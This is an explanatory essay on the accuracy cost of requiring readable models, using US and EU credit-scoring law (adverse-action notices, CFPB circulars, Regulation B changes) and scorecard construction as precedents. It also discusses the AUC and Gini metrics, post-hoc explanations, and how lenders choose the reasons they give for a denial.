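# Explainability Rules in Credit Scoring and Medicine as Precedents for a Legibility Tax

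## What is a legibility tax, and how would we know whether one was still being paid?

A legibility tax is the performance a system loses when it has to work in a form that people can read and check. For example, a bank's rules might let it refuse a loan only on the basis of a short points table. If a more complicated model would have caught more of the borrowers who go on to default, the bank's losses on those additional borrowers are the price of using a table that its staff, customers and supervisors can follow.

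Lending and medicine offer useful evidence about the legibility tax because US rules in both fields attach consequences to whether a person can see the basis of a prediction, and researchers in both have tested readable and opaque models on the same data. The person reading the explanation is often a rejected applicant in lending and a clinician who can overrule the software in medicine.

The phrase comes from AI research. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used it for the accuracy a language model lost on school mathematics when it was trained to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Credit scores and clinical risk tools pose a slightly different problem, because people want to read the model itself, not just its output.

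### Defining the gap

In its simplest form the tax is a subtraction:

legibility tax = performance of the best model a firm could build − performance of the best model it could build that meets the readability rule

The comparison should be between the best model with the rule and the best model without it, because comparing a well-tuned neural network with a carelessly built points table measures the carelessness along with the effect of the rule. The tax can be zero because, as *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) puts it, a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

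Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give the definition a mathematical basis. They avoid the argument over what "interpretable" means by supposing that someone has already sorted all the candidate models into readable and unreadable ones. Because the readable models are a subset of the candidates, the lowest error rate among them can't be below the lowest among all the candidates. With unlimited data, a readability rule therefore either raises the lowest achievable error rate or leaves it unchanged.

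Because real firms have limited data, a rule requiring readable models can improve their predictions. A model fitted to a finite sample picks up some noise along with the pattern, so it predicts less well than the best model in its collection, and this loss is usually greater in a larger collection. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the best opaque model would be wrong on 10% of cases and the best readable one on 12%. If fitting to a small sample adds four points of error to the opaque model and one to the readable model, the opaque model is wrong on 14% of cases and the readable one on 13%. With a huge sample, both additions shrink towards zero and the opaque model is again about two points more accurate. So a rule that didn't reduce accuracy when a lender held a few thousand loan records may start to reduce it once the lender holds millions.

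*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), an essay on what developers give up to make AI systems behave as intended, separates lost performance from the extra money and effort that development takes and from delay before release. Only lost performance counts as the tax here, but a firm can often trade one of these losses for another, for instance by paying analysts to spend several more months on a readable model until it predicts as well as the opaque one.

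### AUC and Gini

Most studies of credit and clinical models report performance as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one. For example, suppose six people borrow money. Ana and Dev default, and the other four repay. Two models rank all six from riskiest to safest.

| Rank | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | Ana (defaulted) | Ana (defaulted) |
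| 2 | Ben (repaid) | Ben (repaid) |
| 3 | Cara (repaid) | Dev (defaulted) |
| 4 | Dev (defaulted) | Cara (repaid) |
| 5 | Eli (repaid) | Eli (repaid) |
| 6 (safest) | Fay (repaid) | Fay (repaid) |

Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives eight pairs. The readable model ranks Ana above all four repayers and Dev above two of them, so it gets six of the eight pairs right, an AUC of 0.75. The opaque model also ranks Dev above Cara, so it gets seven right, an AUC of 0.875. The legibility tax in this toy case is the difference, 0.125.

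Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1. Random ranking scores 0 on this scale rather than 0.5, and perfect ranking still scores 1. The two models above have Ginis of 0.5 and 0.75, so the gap between them is 0.25, twice the gap in AUC. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), for example, lists one model with an AUC of 0.7644 and a Gini of 0.5288. Anyone comparing claims about how much predictive performance a readable model loses has to check whether the figures are AUCs or Ginis.

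Neither number measures money. Both depend only on the order in which a model ranks people, as Laitinen (2025) points out in *Gini Coefficient and AUC in Assessing Predictive Model Performance*, and they give a mistake among the safest applicants the same weight as one near the cut-off where the lender decides. *The shape of an ROC curve in the evaluation of credit scoring* (2024) shows that two credit models with the same AUC can bring a lender different economic benefits. Whether a Gini is high enough also depends on the lender's target. In a worked case on public German loan data, *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be* (2026) examines a scorecard (a model that adds up points for facts about the applicant) with a Gini of 0.602. That is above the minimum of 0.536 implied by a profit target but below the minimum of 0.666 for an operating target. A lender with the profit target might not notice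 a small legibility tax.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

A taxi with a printed tariff might charge $3 to start, $2 a kilometre and $1 extra after midnight. A passenger can work out the fare, catch a mistake and see that leaving before midnight would have saved a dollar. A ride-hailing app might calculate its price in a way the passenger never sees and show the message "Fares are higher because of heavy traffic". The message may be true and may be all the passenger wants to know, but the passenger cannot recompute the price from it, and the app could change the wording without changing the price.

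The tariff is a readable model because its own structure shows how each input changes the output. The app's message is a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces to account for the output of an existing opaque model. As a quick test, an explanation is post-hoc if the decision would be the same without it. The tariff is not post-hoc, since the fare could not be calculated without it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation cannot fully match an opaque model that the firm still needs. If it did, it would be the same model in readable form, and the firm could discard the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person reading it usually cannot tell where. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can misrepresent how the model works. Rudin gives the example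 of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions using race. A defendant would then read that race had decided the prediction, although the original model never used it.

Rudin describes a spectrum of readability, from models in which a person can see how all the variables act together to models that only obey a constraint, such as risk never falling as debt rises. A points table with 400 rows is readable in principle but too long to use at a bank counter, so whether a model is readable enough for a rule depends largely on who is supposed to read it.

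### Five responses to a readability rule

A firm that faces such a rule can respond in five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

1. Pay the cost. The firm uses a readable model although it has a more accurate opaque one, or could build one. The best evidence would be the firm's own side-by-side test on the same applicants or patients, followed by a decision to keep the weaker model because of the rule. A published benchmark can show that a gap exists somewhere, but not that this firm is bearing it.

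2. Shrink the cost with better readable models. The gap between the best readable and best opaque models of the same date should narrow, and firms should be using the newer readable forms. Credit researchers have been trying this for some time. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a line of work that keeps a readable baseline and adds a component for the patterns the baseline misses. A stream of such papers with no sign of the models in use would show only that the option exists.

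3. Substitute a post-hoc explanation. An opaque model makes the decision that the rule covers, and a separate method, such as one based on Shapley values (which divide a model's output among its inputs), supplies the reasons. Firms' model documentation, vendors' manuals and regulators' reviews would show this. The accuracy comes back, but it is much less clear that the reader has got what the rule was meant to secure. Rudin made this complaint about European data-protection law, which on her reading asks for an explanation and not for an interpretable model.

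4. Move the opaque model to a use outside the rule. A lender might keep a points table for approvals and let a neural network choose which households receive an advertisement, since nobody has applied at that stage and nobody is refused. The signs would be opaque models clustering just beyond the rule's boundary, or firms redescribing a product so that it falls on the other side.

5. Get the rule weakened. Comment letters, lobbying disclosures and before-and-after versions of the legal text would show the attempt. What firms do next matters as much. If regulators relax a rule and nobody changes models, the rule was probably not what had been holding firms back.

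One firm can do several of these at once, so a single fact such as "most banks still use scorecards" proves very little.

In his essay, Leike argues that companies in a competitive market cannot sustain a significant tax unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them, because customers will go to a rival that avoids it. He suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He was writing about companies that sell language models. Applied to credit, his argument implies that a rule binding every lender equally is much easier to sustain than one that leaves out some of their competitors.

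### When a cost only looks sustained

If lenders kept using points tables for decades after more powerful methods appeared, that could mean they bore a legibility tax every year, or equally that the tax was always close to zero.

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued for the second reading. Simple methods capture the large, obvious patterns first, so later methods can only improve on what remains. He took ten data sets at random and measured how much of the possible improvement over always guessing the more common outcome came from linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest statistical methods for sorting cases into classes. In the Pima data, for example, guessing was wrong 35% of the time, the linear method 22.1% and the best method he could find 19.8%, so the linear method achieved 85% of the possible gain, the lowest share of the ten. The measure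 can make the linear method look better than it is, as Hand acknowledged after a colleague, Willi Sauerbrei, pointed this out. In another of the data sets, the linear method scored 91% but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method.

His lending example is harder to dismiss. Using unsecured two-year loans that a large UK bank made between 1993 and 1997, he built a linear model and a decision tree on early customers and applied both to later ones. The tree was clearly better at first, but its lead started to fade around the 40,000th customer as the kind of person applying changed. The bank could not have known which early customers were good until their loans had run for two years, and by then it had reached roughly the 40,000th customer. The tree's advantage was therefore fading at about the time the bank could first have used it. The example covers only one bank and one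 pair of methods, and a lender that learns from early defaults need not wait the full two years. Still, it suggests that a gap between models in a laboratory test may not carry over to actual lending.

There is also a theoretical reason the gap might be small. On many data sets, a large number of quite different models predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise produces this effect. Whether a borrower will lose a job next spring is partly chance, which no model can predict, and when many models perform about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. Recognising a chair in a photograph involves little chance, and complex neural networks are far more accurate at it than simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019)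 suggests, as a rough practical check, that when many different methods score about the same on a data set, a simple and accurate model probably exists for it.

Recent medical data fit that pattern. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a readable additive model scored 0.8430 and four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. A fifth opaque model, which used only a subsample of the data, scored 0.0042 lower than the readable one. The gap may be larger in consumer credit. The hybrid-scoring paper uses as its baseline a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, which found that ensembles (models that combine many smaller ones) consistently gained 3 to 5 AUC points, or hundredths of AUC. That is 6 to 10 points of Gini, and a gain of 6.4 would have lifted the German scorecard above the stricter of its two floors. Gains on one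 data set do not carry over exactly to another, but a loss of that size would be worth avoiding.

Even where a gap is real, firms may keep readable models for reasons unrelated to a rule. Rudin's team spent years predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy maintenance records. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could read the simpler model, they spotted faults in the data, and the team improved the predictions by fixing those faults. Computing time can matter too. In the cardiovascular study, the readable model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the opaque models needed more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

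Firms may also choose opaque models that are no more accurate than readable ones, because a secret formula is easier to sell than a simple rule. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a three-line rule using age, sex and past offences has similar error rates on data from one Florida county. An industry's move to opaque models is therefore weak evidence that readable ones performed much worse.

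The most informative comparison is between cases where a rule applies and cases where it does not. Suppose a lender uses a points table for loans the rule covers and an opaque model for similar loans it does not cover. If the lender's own tests show that the opaque model performs better on both, it is very probably paying a legibility tax on the covered loans. If it uses the points table for all its loans, the rule is unlikely to be the reason. Firms rarely publish such tests. In a 2018 paper, Rudin proposed requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were, which would measure the gap when the firm chooses a model.

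## What must a lender tell someone it turns down?

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the person its main reasons or tell them that they have a right to ask for them. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to other characteristics, including race, religion, national origin and age, and added the duty to give reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board first issued in 1975. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011 and republished it with only technical changes.

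A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse-action notice, a letter giving the reasons. It must also send one after closing an existing account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

### What the notice must contain

A lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can give its reasons in the notice or, under the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. It must then answer a request within 30 days.

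Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives for a denial to be specific and to include the principal ones. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant might find it odd, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

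Suppose a lender's scorecard rates an applicant on six facts and she falls 18 points short of the pass mark. She lost the most points for late payments, followed by a recent move and then the age of the car she wants to buy. A notice listing "delinquent credit obligations, length of residence, age of automobile" would meet the rule. The lender doesn't have to tell her the pass mark, the points she lost on each item, or that a longer stay at her address would have helped.

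The regulation and its commentary give several examples of wording that passes or fails:

| Wording of the notice | What the lender did | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our minimum score" | Refused her because her total was too low | No |
| "Length of residence" | Scored her down for a recent move | Yes |
| "Age of automobile" | Scored her down for the age of the car | Yes, even if she cannot see the connection with repaying |
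| "Insufficient credit references" | Considered references from banks only | No, but "insufficient bank references" would do |
| "We obtained a credit report" | Refused her because the report showed missed payments | No |

The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders may choose how to identify the principal reasons from a score, within limits that mainly affect scorecard design.

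When a lender decides in stages, the reasons it gives must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the scorecard but a loan officer turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scorecard covered the same facts. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the review. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must give that fact as the reason. By the same logic, a lender could not let an opaque model make the decision and then take its reasons from a readable scorecard run alongside it.

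The notice gives the applicant much less information than a readable model would, because she cannot use it to recompute her score. The lender has the heavier burden, because it must know which factors actually drove each refusal. If it uses a points table, it can identify them by subtraction.

The commentary sets no minimum share of the decision that the listed reasons must cover, which is a problem when a model uses many inputs. If an applicant falls short because of small losses spread over 1,000 inputs, the four largest might account for only a tenth of the shortfall. Listing them would be accurate but would leave most of the refusal unexplained.

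The duty is also limited to applications. When someone asks what mortgage they might get, a lender that tells them the amount and rate they could qualify for can treat the request as an inquiry and need not send a notice. But if the lender says it would refuse them because of a bankruptcy, it has denied an application and must follow the notice rules. Section 1002.9 does not cover a lender's choice of whom to advertise to.

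### What the reasons are for

In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court gave the notice two purposes, consumer protection and education. It reasoned that lenders who know they must explain a refusal should be less willing to discriminate, an argument another appeals court repeated in *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004). As for education, the Senate committee that reported on the 1976 amendments expected applicants to use the reasons to improve their credit standing or correct a lender's mistake. It also hoped the notices would increase competition among lenders.

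These purposes require different amounts of information. Naming the factor is usually enough to expose a mistake, since a person who has never missed a payment will know that "delinquent credit obligations" is wrong. The name is less useful for learning how to improve. If the notice gives "number of credit accounts" as a reason, the applicant may not know whether to open another account or close one, and the lender does not have to tell them.

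The deterrent effect is even harder to judge. A lender that scores people on where they shop has to say so in writing, and embarrassment may lead it to drop the factor. But each letter covers one applicant, so no single letter will show that a lender refuses Black applicants far more often than white applicants who repay equally well.

### The separate duty for credit scores

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that used a credit score and refused someone partly because of information in a credit report must also disclose the score and list the "key factors" that lowered it. The law generally limits these to four, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The same duty applies to landlords, employers and insurers who act on such reports.

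The two lists can differ. Suppose an applicant has a score of 640, held down by high card balances and a recent late payment, and the lender refuses the loan mainly because her income is too low. The FCRA list would include the balances and the late payment, while the ECOA list would include her income. The commentary states that sending the FCRA list does not satisfy the duty to provide the ECOA list.

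The FCRA is stricter than Regulation B in one respect, because it requires the key factors to be listed in order of their importance to the individual's score. Ranking them for each person is easy with a points table and much harder with an opaque model.

### How the CFPB applied the rule to opaque models

By 2022 some lenders were using models whose decisions even their own staff could not easily explain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that these lenders must still give specific reasons, because the duty applies equally to every credit decision, whatever the technology. A lender therefore may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and it cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own model.

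This amounts to a conditional ban. A lender could use an opaque model, such as a neural network or a large tree ensemble, only if it could identify the factors responsible for each refusal. The CFPB did not tell lenders to use scorecards.

The obvious way to do that is a post-hoc explanation. In an endnote, the CFPB observed that such methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check that the approximations are accurate, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". This is the part of the circular that bears most directly on the legibility tax. If lenders can validate explanations of opaque models, they can follow the notice rule with little or no loss of accuracy; otherwise, the rule pushes them back towards readable models.

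The CFPB did not specify how to validate an explanation, and gave no test, error rate or example of a method that passed. Validation is also difficult in principle, because a lender needs some independent way of knowing what drove a refusal before it can judge whether the explanation is right. Rudin's objection that readers usually can't tell where an explanation is wrong applies to the lender as well as the applicant.

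Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons for denying credit, and lenders using unusual data could be tempted to tick the closest one. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) warned that this would not comply. If a model counts an applicant's profession against her, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of its pay. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of the kind of shop they use, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should give details such as the type of business or the goods.

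The shopping example had a precedent. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces consumer credit law, alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit lines for using businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The 2023 circular gives lenders a reason to avoid unusual data but does not restrict the form of the model. A lender that scores people on where they shop would have to tell some of them so, whether it used a points table or a neural network. A lender that avoids such data because disclosing it would be embarrassing may lose some accuracy. Comparing readable and opaque models on the same data would not reveal that loss, because it comes from the choice of inputs.

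### The circulars' withdrawal in 2025

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, 2022-03 and 2023-03, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), includes both, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* list gives the same date for each.

Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, gave three reasons for withdrawing all 67 documents. The agency now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. It was cutting back its own enforcement, which it considered a duplicate of other regulators' work. And he did not think anyone had relied on non-binding guidance enough to justify keeping it. He added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because staff would review each document and might reissue some. In the meantime, the agency would not prioritize action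 against firms that departed from the guidance.

The circulars were policy statements that had never imposed legal duties, so withdrawing them did not change the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that publishes legal manuals for consumers' lawyers, told those lawyers that the statute, Regulation B and its official commentary all remained unchanged, that courts could still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive, and that a later director could restore the circulars without a formal rulemaking (NCLC, 2025). It also claimed that the CFPB had criticised no specific interpretation. That is slightly too strong, because a footnote in the notice criticises an opinion on fees for account information, but the notice does not criticise either credit circular.

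Most of what the circulars contained can be derived from the surviving texts. The commentary still requires reasons to describe the factors actually scored, and it still rules out ticking the nearest box on a form. Losing the endnote on post-hoc explanations matters more. The need to validate them follows from the duty to be accurate, but the commentary doesn't mention explanation methods, and no current CFPB document directs lenders to check them.

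Enforcement has also become less likely. The CFPB's notice left enforcement to other federal agencies and the states, though applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in *Fischl* and *Treadway* did. The withdrawal is therefore a useful but rough test of the rule's effect. If lenders switched to opaque models soon after May 2025, fear of the CFPB had probably been restraining them, since the wording of the law did not change.

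### The 2026 change to discrimination law

The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, in a final rule that took effect on 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the rule did not amend the adverse-action section. Its largest change concerned disparate impact, the legal theory that a policy can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group even if nobody intended to discriminate.

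Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on where they shop, which leads it to refuse Black applicants twice as often as white applicants. Under the old regulation, that could be unlawful unless the lender had a legitimate business need that no method with less unequal results could meet as well. Under the new regulation, the lender breaks the rule only if it intended the shopping data to stand in for race. Refused applicants would still get a letter citing the shopping data.

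Disparate impact liability gave lenders a second reason to understand their models. A lender defending a policy had to know which inputs caused the gap between groups and how much accuracy it would lose by replacing them. The notice rule requires a lender to know only why it refused each applicant.

Some evidence suggests that lenders were paying for that kind of analysis. The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against the rule include SolasAI, which sells software for detecting, explaining and reducing bias in credit models, and BLDS, a statistical consultancy. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), both have lost work as lenders reorganise in response to the rule. They must show harm to sue, so they have an incentive to stress their losses. If the claim is right, though, lenders put some of their effort into understanding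 their models because of discrimination law, and would have done so without the notice rule.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs filed the case in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. The central dispute is over the statute's wording. The CFPB argues that the best reading of ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims, so it need not weigh other considerations such as the law's purpose. The plaintiffs reply that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, the same phrase the Supreme Court considered when it recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. They also challenge the process, including a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving.

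The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case continues. Under Judge Beryl Howell's timetable, the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary*). The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a separate suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced it for NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

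Even if the rule survives, many lenders will still have to watch for unequal effects. The law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that state fair-lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, may still allow disparate-impact claims. A national lender that uses one model everywhere may therefore keep testing it for such effects.

The same rule narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban used to cover a lender's "acts or practices", which could include where it advertised, but now covers only statements. Lenders already did not have to give reasons to people they chose not to advertise to, and they now face less risk under ECOA when a model makes that choice.

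### The European approach

In the European Union, data-protection law applies to credit decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. When such a decision is allowed, for example because a contract requires it, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 15 lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

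It was unclear at first whether the EU's rules on automated decisions covered credit scores, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to do so.

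In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court then considered what the explanation should contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

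The European rule goes further than the American one in that the applicant should learn how the data mattered, for example that two more years at the same address would have brought approval. A US lender can write only "length of residence". The American rule is wider in other ways, because the lender must give its reasons, or offer to give them, even if the applicant doesn't know the law, and the duty covers loan officers' decisions as well as automated ones.

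The European standard doesn't require a readable model either. A lender can find out whether two more years at an address would have changed a refusal by changing only that input and running the model again, which works for a neural network as well as for a points table. The answer could mislead if other inputs would have changed too, such as the length of the applicant's credit history.

The EU's AI Act classes AI used to judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except where the purpose is to detect fraud. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for lenders to interpret the output, and lenders must have people who can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. Credit scoring falls under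 the earlier date.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. Its article on human oversight mentions interpretation tools and methods as one way for staff to understand an output. The Act would have little need for such tools if it required readable models, so the drafters seem to have expected some lenders to keep opaque models and explain them afterwards.

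## How does a scorecard work, and why does it fit the notice rule?

A lender that uses a points table can find its reasons for refusing an applicant by subtraction. How analysts build the table explains why this works and why two lenders with identical tables could give the same applicant different reasons.

### Building the table

The analyst starts with past customers and labels each account good or bad. "Bad" might mean the customer was ever 90 days late. The accounts must be old enough that most of the ones that will go bad have already done so. That typically takes 18 to 24 months for credit cards and three to five years for mortgages, according to *Credit Risk Scorecards*, a mid-2000s manual for people who build these models. Its rule of thumb is about 2,000 good accounts and 2,000 bad ones for each scorecard.

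The analyst then divides each characteristic, such as age or time at an address, into bands and measures how well each band separates good accounts from bad ones. The usual measure is the weight of evidence (WoE):

WoE = ln(share of all good accounts in the band ÷ share of all bad accounts in the band)

In the manual's example of 40,000 accounts, people aged 23 to 26 hold 13.61% of the good accounts and 28.13% of the bad ones. The ratio is 0.48, and its natural logarithm, −0.73, is the band's weight. A negative weight means the band has more than its share of bad accounts. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that a weight of zero marks the average risk of the whole population. People whose age is missing get their own band.

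Because each band has its own weight, the model can handle risk that both rises and falls across a characteristic's range. For example, North American borrowers who use very little of their available credit are riskier than moderate users, and heavy users are riskier still.

Simply adding up the weights would count some risks twice, since young applicants also tend to have short credit histories. The analyst therefore normally fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, which gives each characteristic a multiplier (β) that allows for the overlap:

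ln(odds of repaying) = a + β₁ × WoE₁ + … + βₙ × WoEₙ

The odds are the number of good accounts for each bad one, and *a* is a constant. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes the last step, which turns these log-odds into points so that a fixed number of extra points always doubles the odds:

Score = Offset + Factor × ln(odds)

Factor = points to double the odds ÷ ln 2

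Suppose a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 extra points to double the odds. The factor is 20 ÷ 0.693, or 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50, or 487.12. The lender shares the offset and the constant equally among the *n* characteristics, so each band is worth:

Points = (β × WoE + a ÷ n) × Factor + Offset ÷ n

The table below applies this formula to five of the manual's seven age bands. The regression results are invented. The example uses ten characteristics, a multiplier of 0.8 for age and a constant of 2.24, which is the natural logarithm of the sample's ratio of good accounts to bad ones, 9.4.

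| Age | Share of good accounts | Share of bad accounts | WoE | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 2.38% | 3.65% | −0.43 | 45 |
| 18–22 | 8.41% | 25.00% | −1.09 | 30 |
| 23–26 | 13.61% | 28.13% | −0.73 | 38 |
| 27–29 | 22.40% | 23.44% | −0.05 | 54 |
| 35–44 | 18.81% | 5.21% | 1.28 | 85 |

Someone aged 35 to 44 gets 47 points more than someone aged 23 to 26, which multiplies the estimated odds of repaying by about five. The ratio in the raw data was about seven and a half, but the 0.8 multiplier removes the part of the difference that other characteristics already capture. Once the lender rounds the points, anyone can add up a total by hand, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out.

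The scorecard is readable because each fact adds a fixed number of points whatever the other facts are, but this is also its main limitation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a borrower using 85% of her available credit. A scorecard gives this fact the same weight whether she has a clean 15-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments. A model made of many decision trees can treat the two cases differently. Lenders can recover some of that flexibility by building separate scorecards for different groups of applicants.

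Analysts restrict scorecards further so that staff will find them plausible. The manual recommends using between 8 and 15 characteristics, with bands whose points rise or fall as lending experience would suggest. The analyst finds such bands by trial and error, and may have to accept a slightly weaker fit. The manual argues that the lost detail is mostly quirks of the sample, so the simpler table will keep working for longer.

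Readability can also expose bad data. A lender knows only whether the applicants it approved repaid. The manual describes a case in which loan officers had approved just 60 of 1,000 applicants with serious past delinquencies. They had picked the 60 carefully, and most repaid, so a scorecard fitted to approved accounts alone would give extra points for serious delinquency. Analysts correct for this by estimating how the rejected applicants would have behaved. If they forgot to, a loan officer could spot the mistake in the scorecard's table.

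### Choosing the reasons

The applicant in the previous section lost points on late payments, a recent move and an old car. But a loss can only be measured against a baseline number of points, and the scorecard doesn't define one.

The CFPB commentary describes two methods that satisfy the rule. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average can be that of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or that of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

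An invented scorecard has a pass mark of 175 and four characteristics: utilisation (the share of available credit in use), time since the last delinquency, age of the credit file, and recent inquiries by other lenders. An applicant scores 110, so the lender refuses her. The figures in brackets show how far she falls below each comparison.

| | Utilisation | Time since delinquency | File age | Inquiries | Total |
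|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 15 | 30 | 25 | 40 | 110 |
| Average, just above the pass mark | 50 (35) | 40 (10) | 45 (20) | 44 (4) | 179 |
| Average, all applicants | 55 (40) | 56 (26) | 48 (23) | 44 (4) | 203 |
| Maximum possible | 75 (60) | 70 (40) | 60 (35) | 50 (10) | 255 |

Utilisation comes first in every comparison. File age is second when the lender compares her with people who only just passed, and delinquency is second when it compares her with all applicants or with the maximum. In a letter giving two reasons, the second would therefore be either her short credit history or her missed payments, depending on the method. A letter giving three would list the same factors whichever method the lender used. But a real scorecard has 8 to 15 characteristics and a letter gives no more than about four reasons, so the lender has to leave out most of the factors.

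The commentary doesn't mention the maximum, so a lender using it would have to argue that its results are substantially similar to those of one of the two listed methods. The commentary doesn't define how similar they must be. In this example the maximum gives the same order as the all-applicants average, so the lender would have a reasonable case, though it might not with a different scorecard.

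But a good argument against using the maximum is that it counts points hardly anyone gets. The average person who just passed is 30 points short of the maximum on delinquency, so this applicant shares most of her 40-point shortfall there with people the lender approved. A refused applicant probably wants to know what separated her from those who got the loan, and comparing her with people just above the pass mark comes closer to showing that. The case for using the average of all applicants is mainly practical, because that average doesn't change when the lender moves its pass mark.

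Some lenders instead rank the shortfalls as percentages of the average. On the all-applicants row, that would move file age back into second place, at 48% against 46% for delinquency. The manual's first suggestion is a "neutral score", the points a characteristic earns when its weight of evidence is zero. In its example the neutral score is 31, and an applicant who scores 20 for inquiries, 22 for postal code and 25 for utilisation gets those as her top three reasons.

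According to the manual, a score below neutral means a better-than-even chance of going bad. This is wrong because a weight of zero means average risk, and only 9.6% of the accounts in the manual's age example went bad. The neutral score also differs from the average score. Across all seven age bands in the earlier example, the average applicant gets about 62 points for age, while the neutral score is 55. Shortfalls on age would therefore look about seven points larger under the commentary's all-applicants method than under the neutral one.

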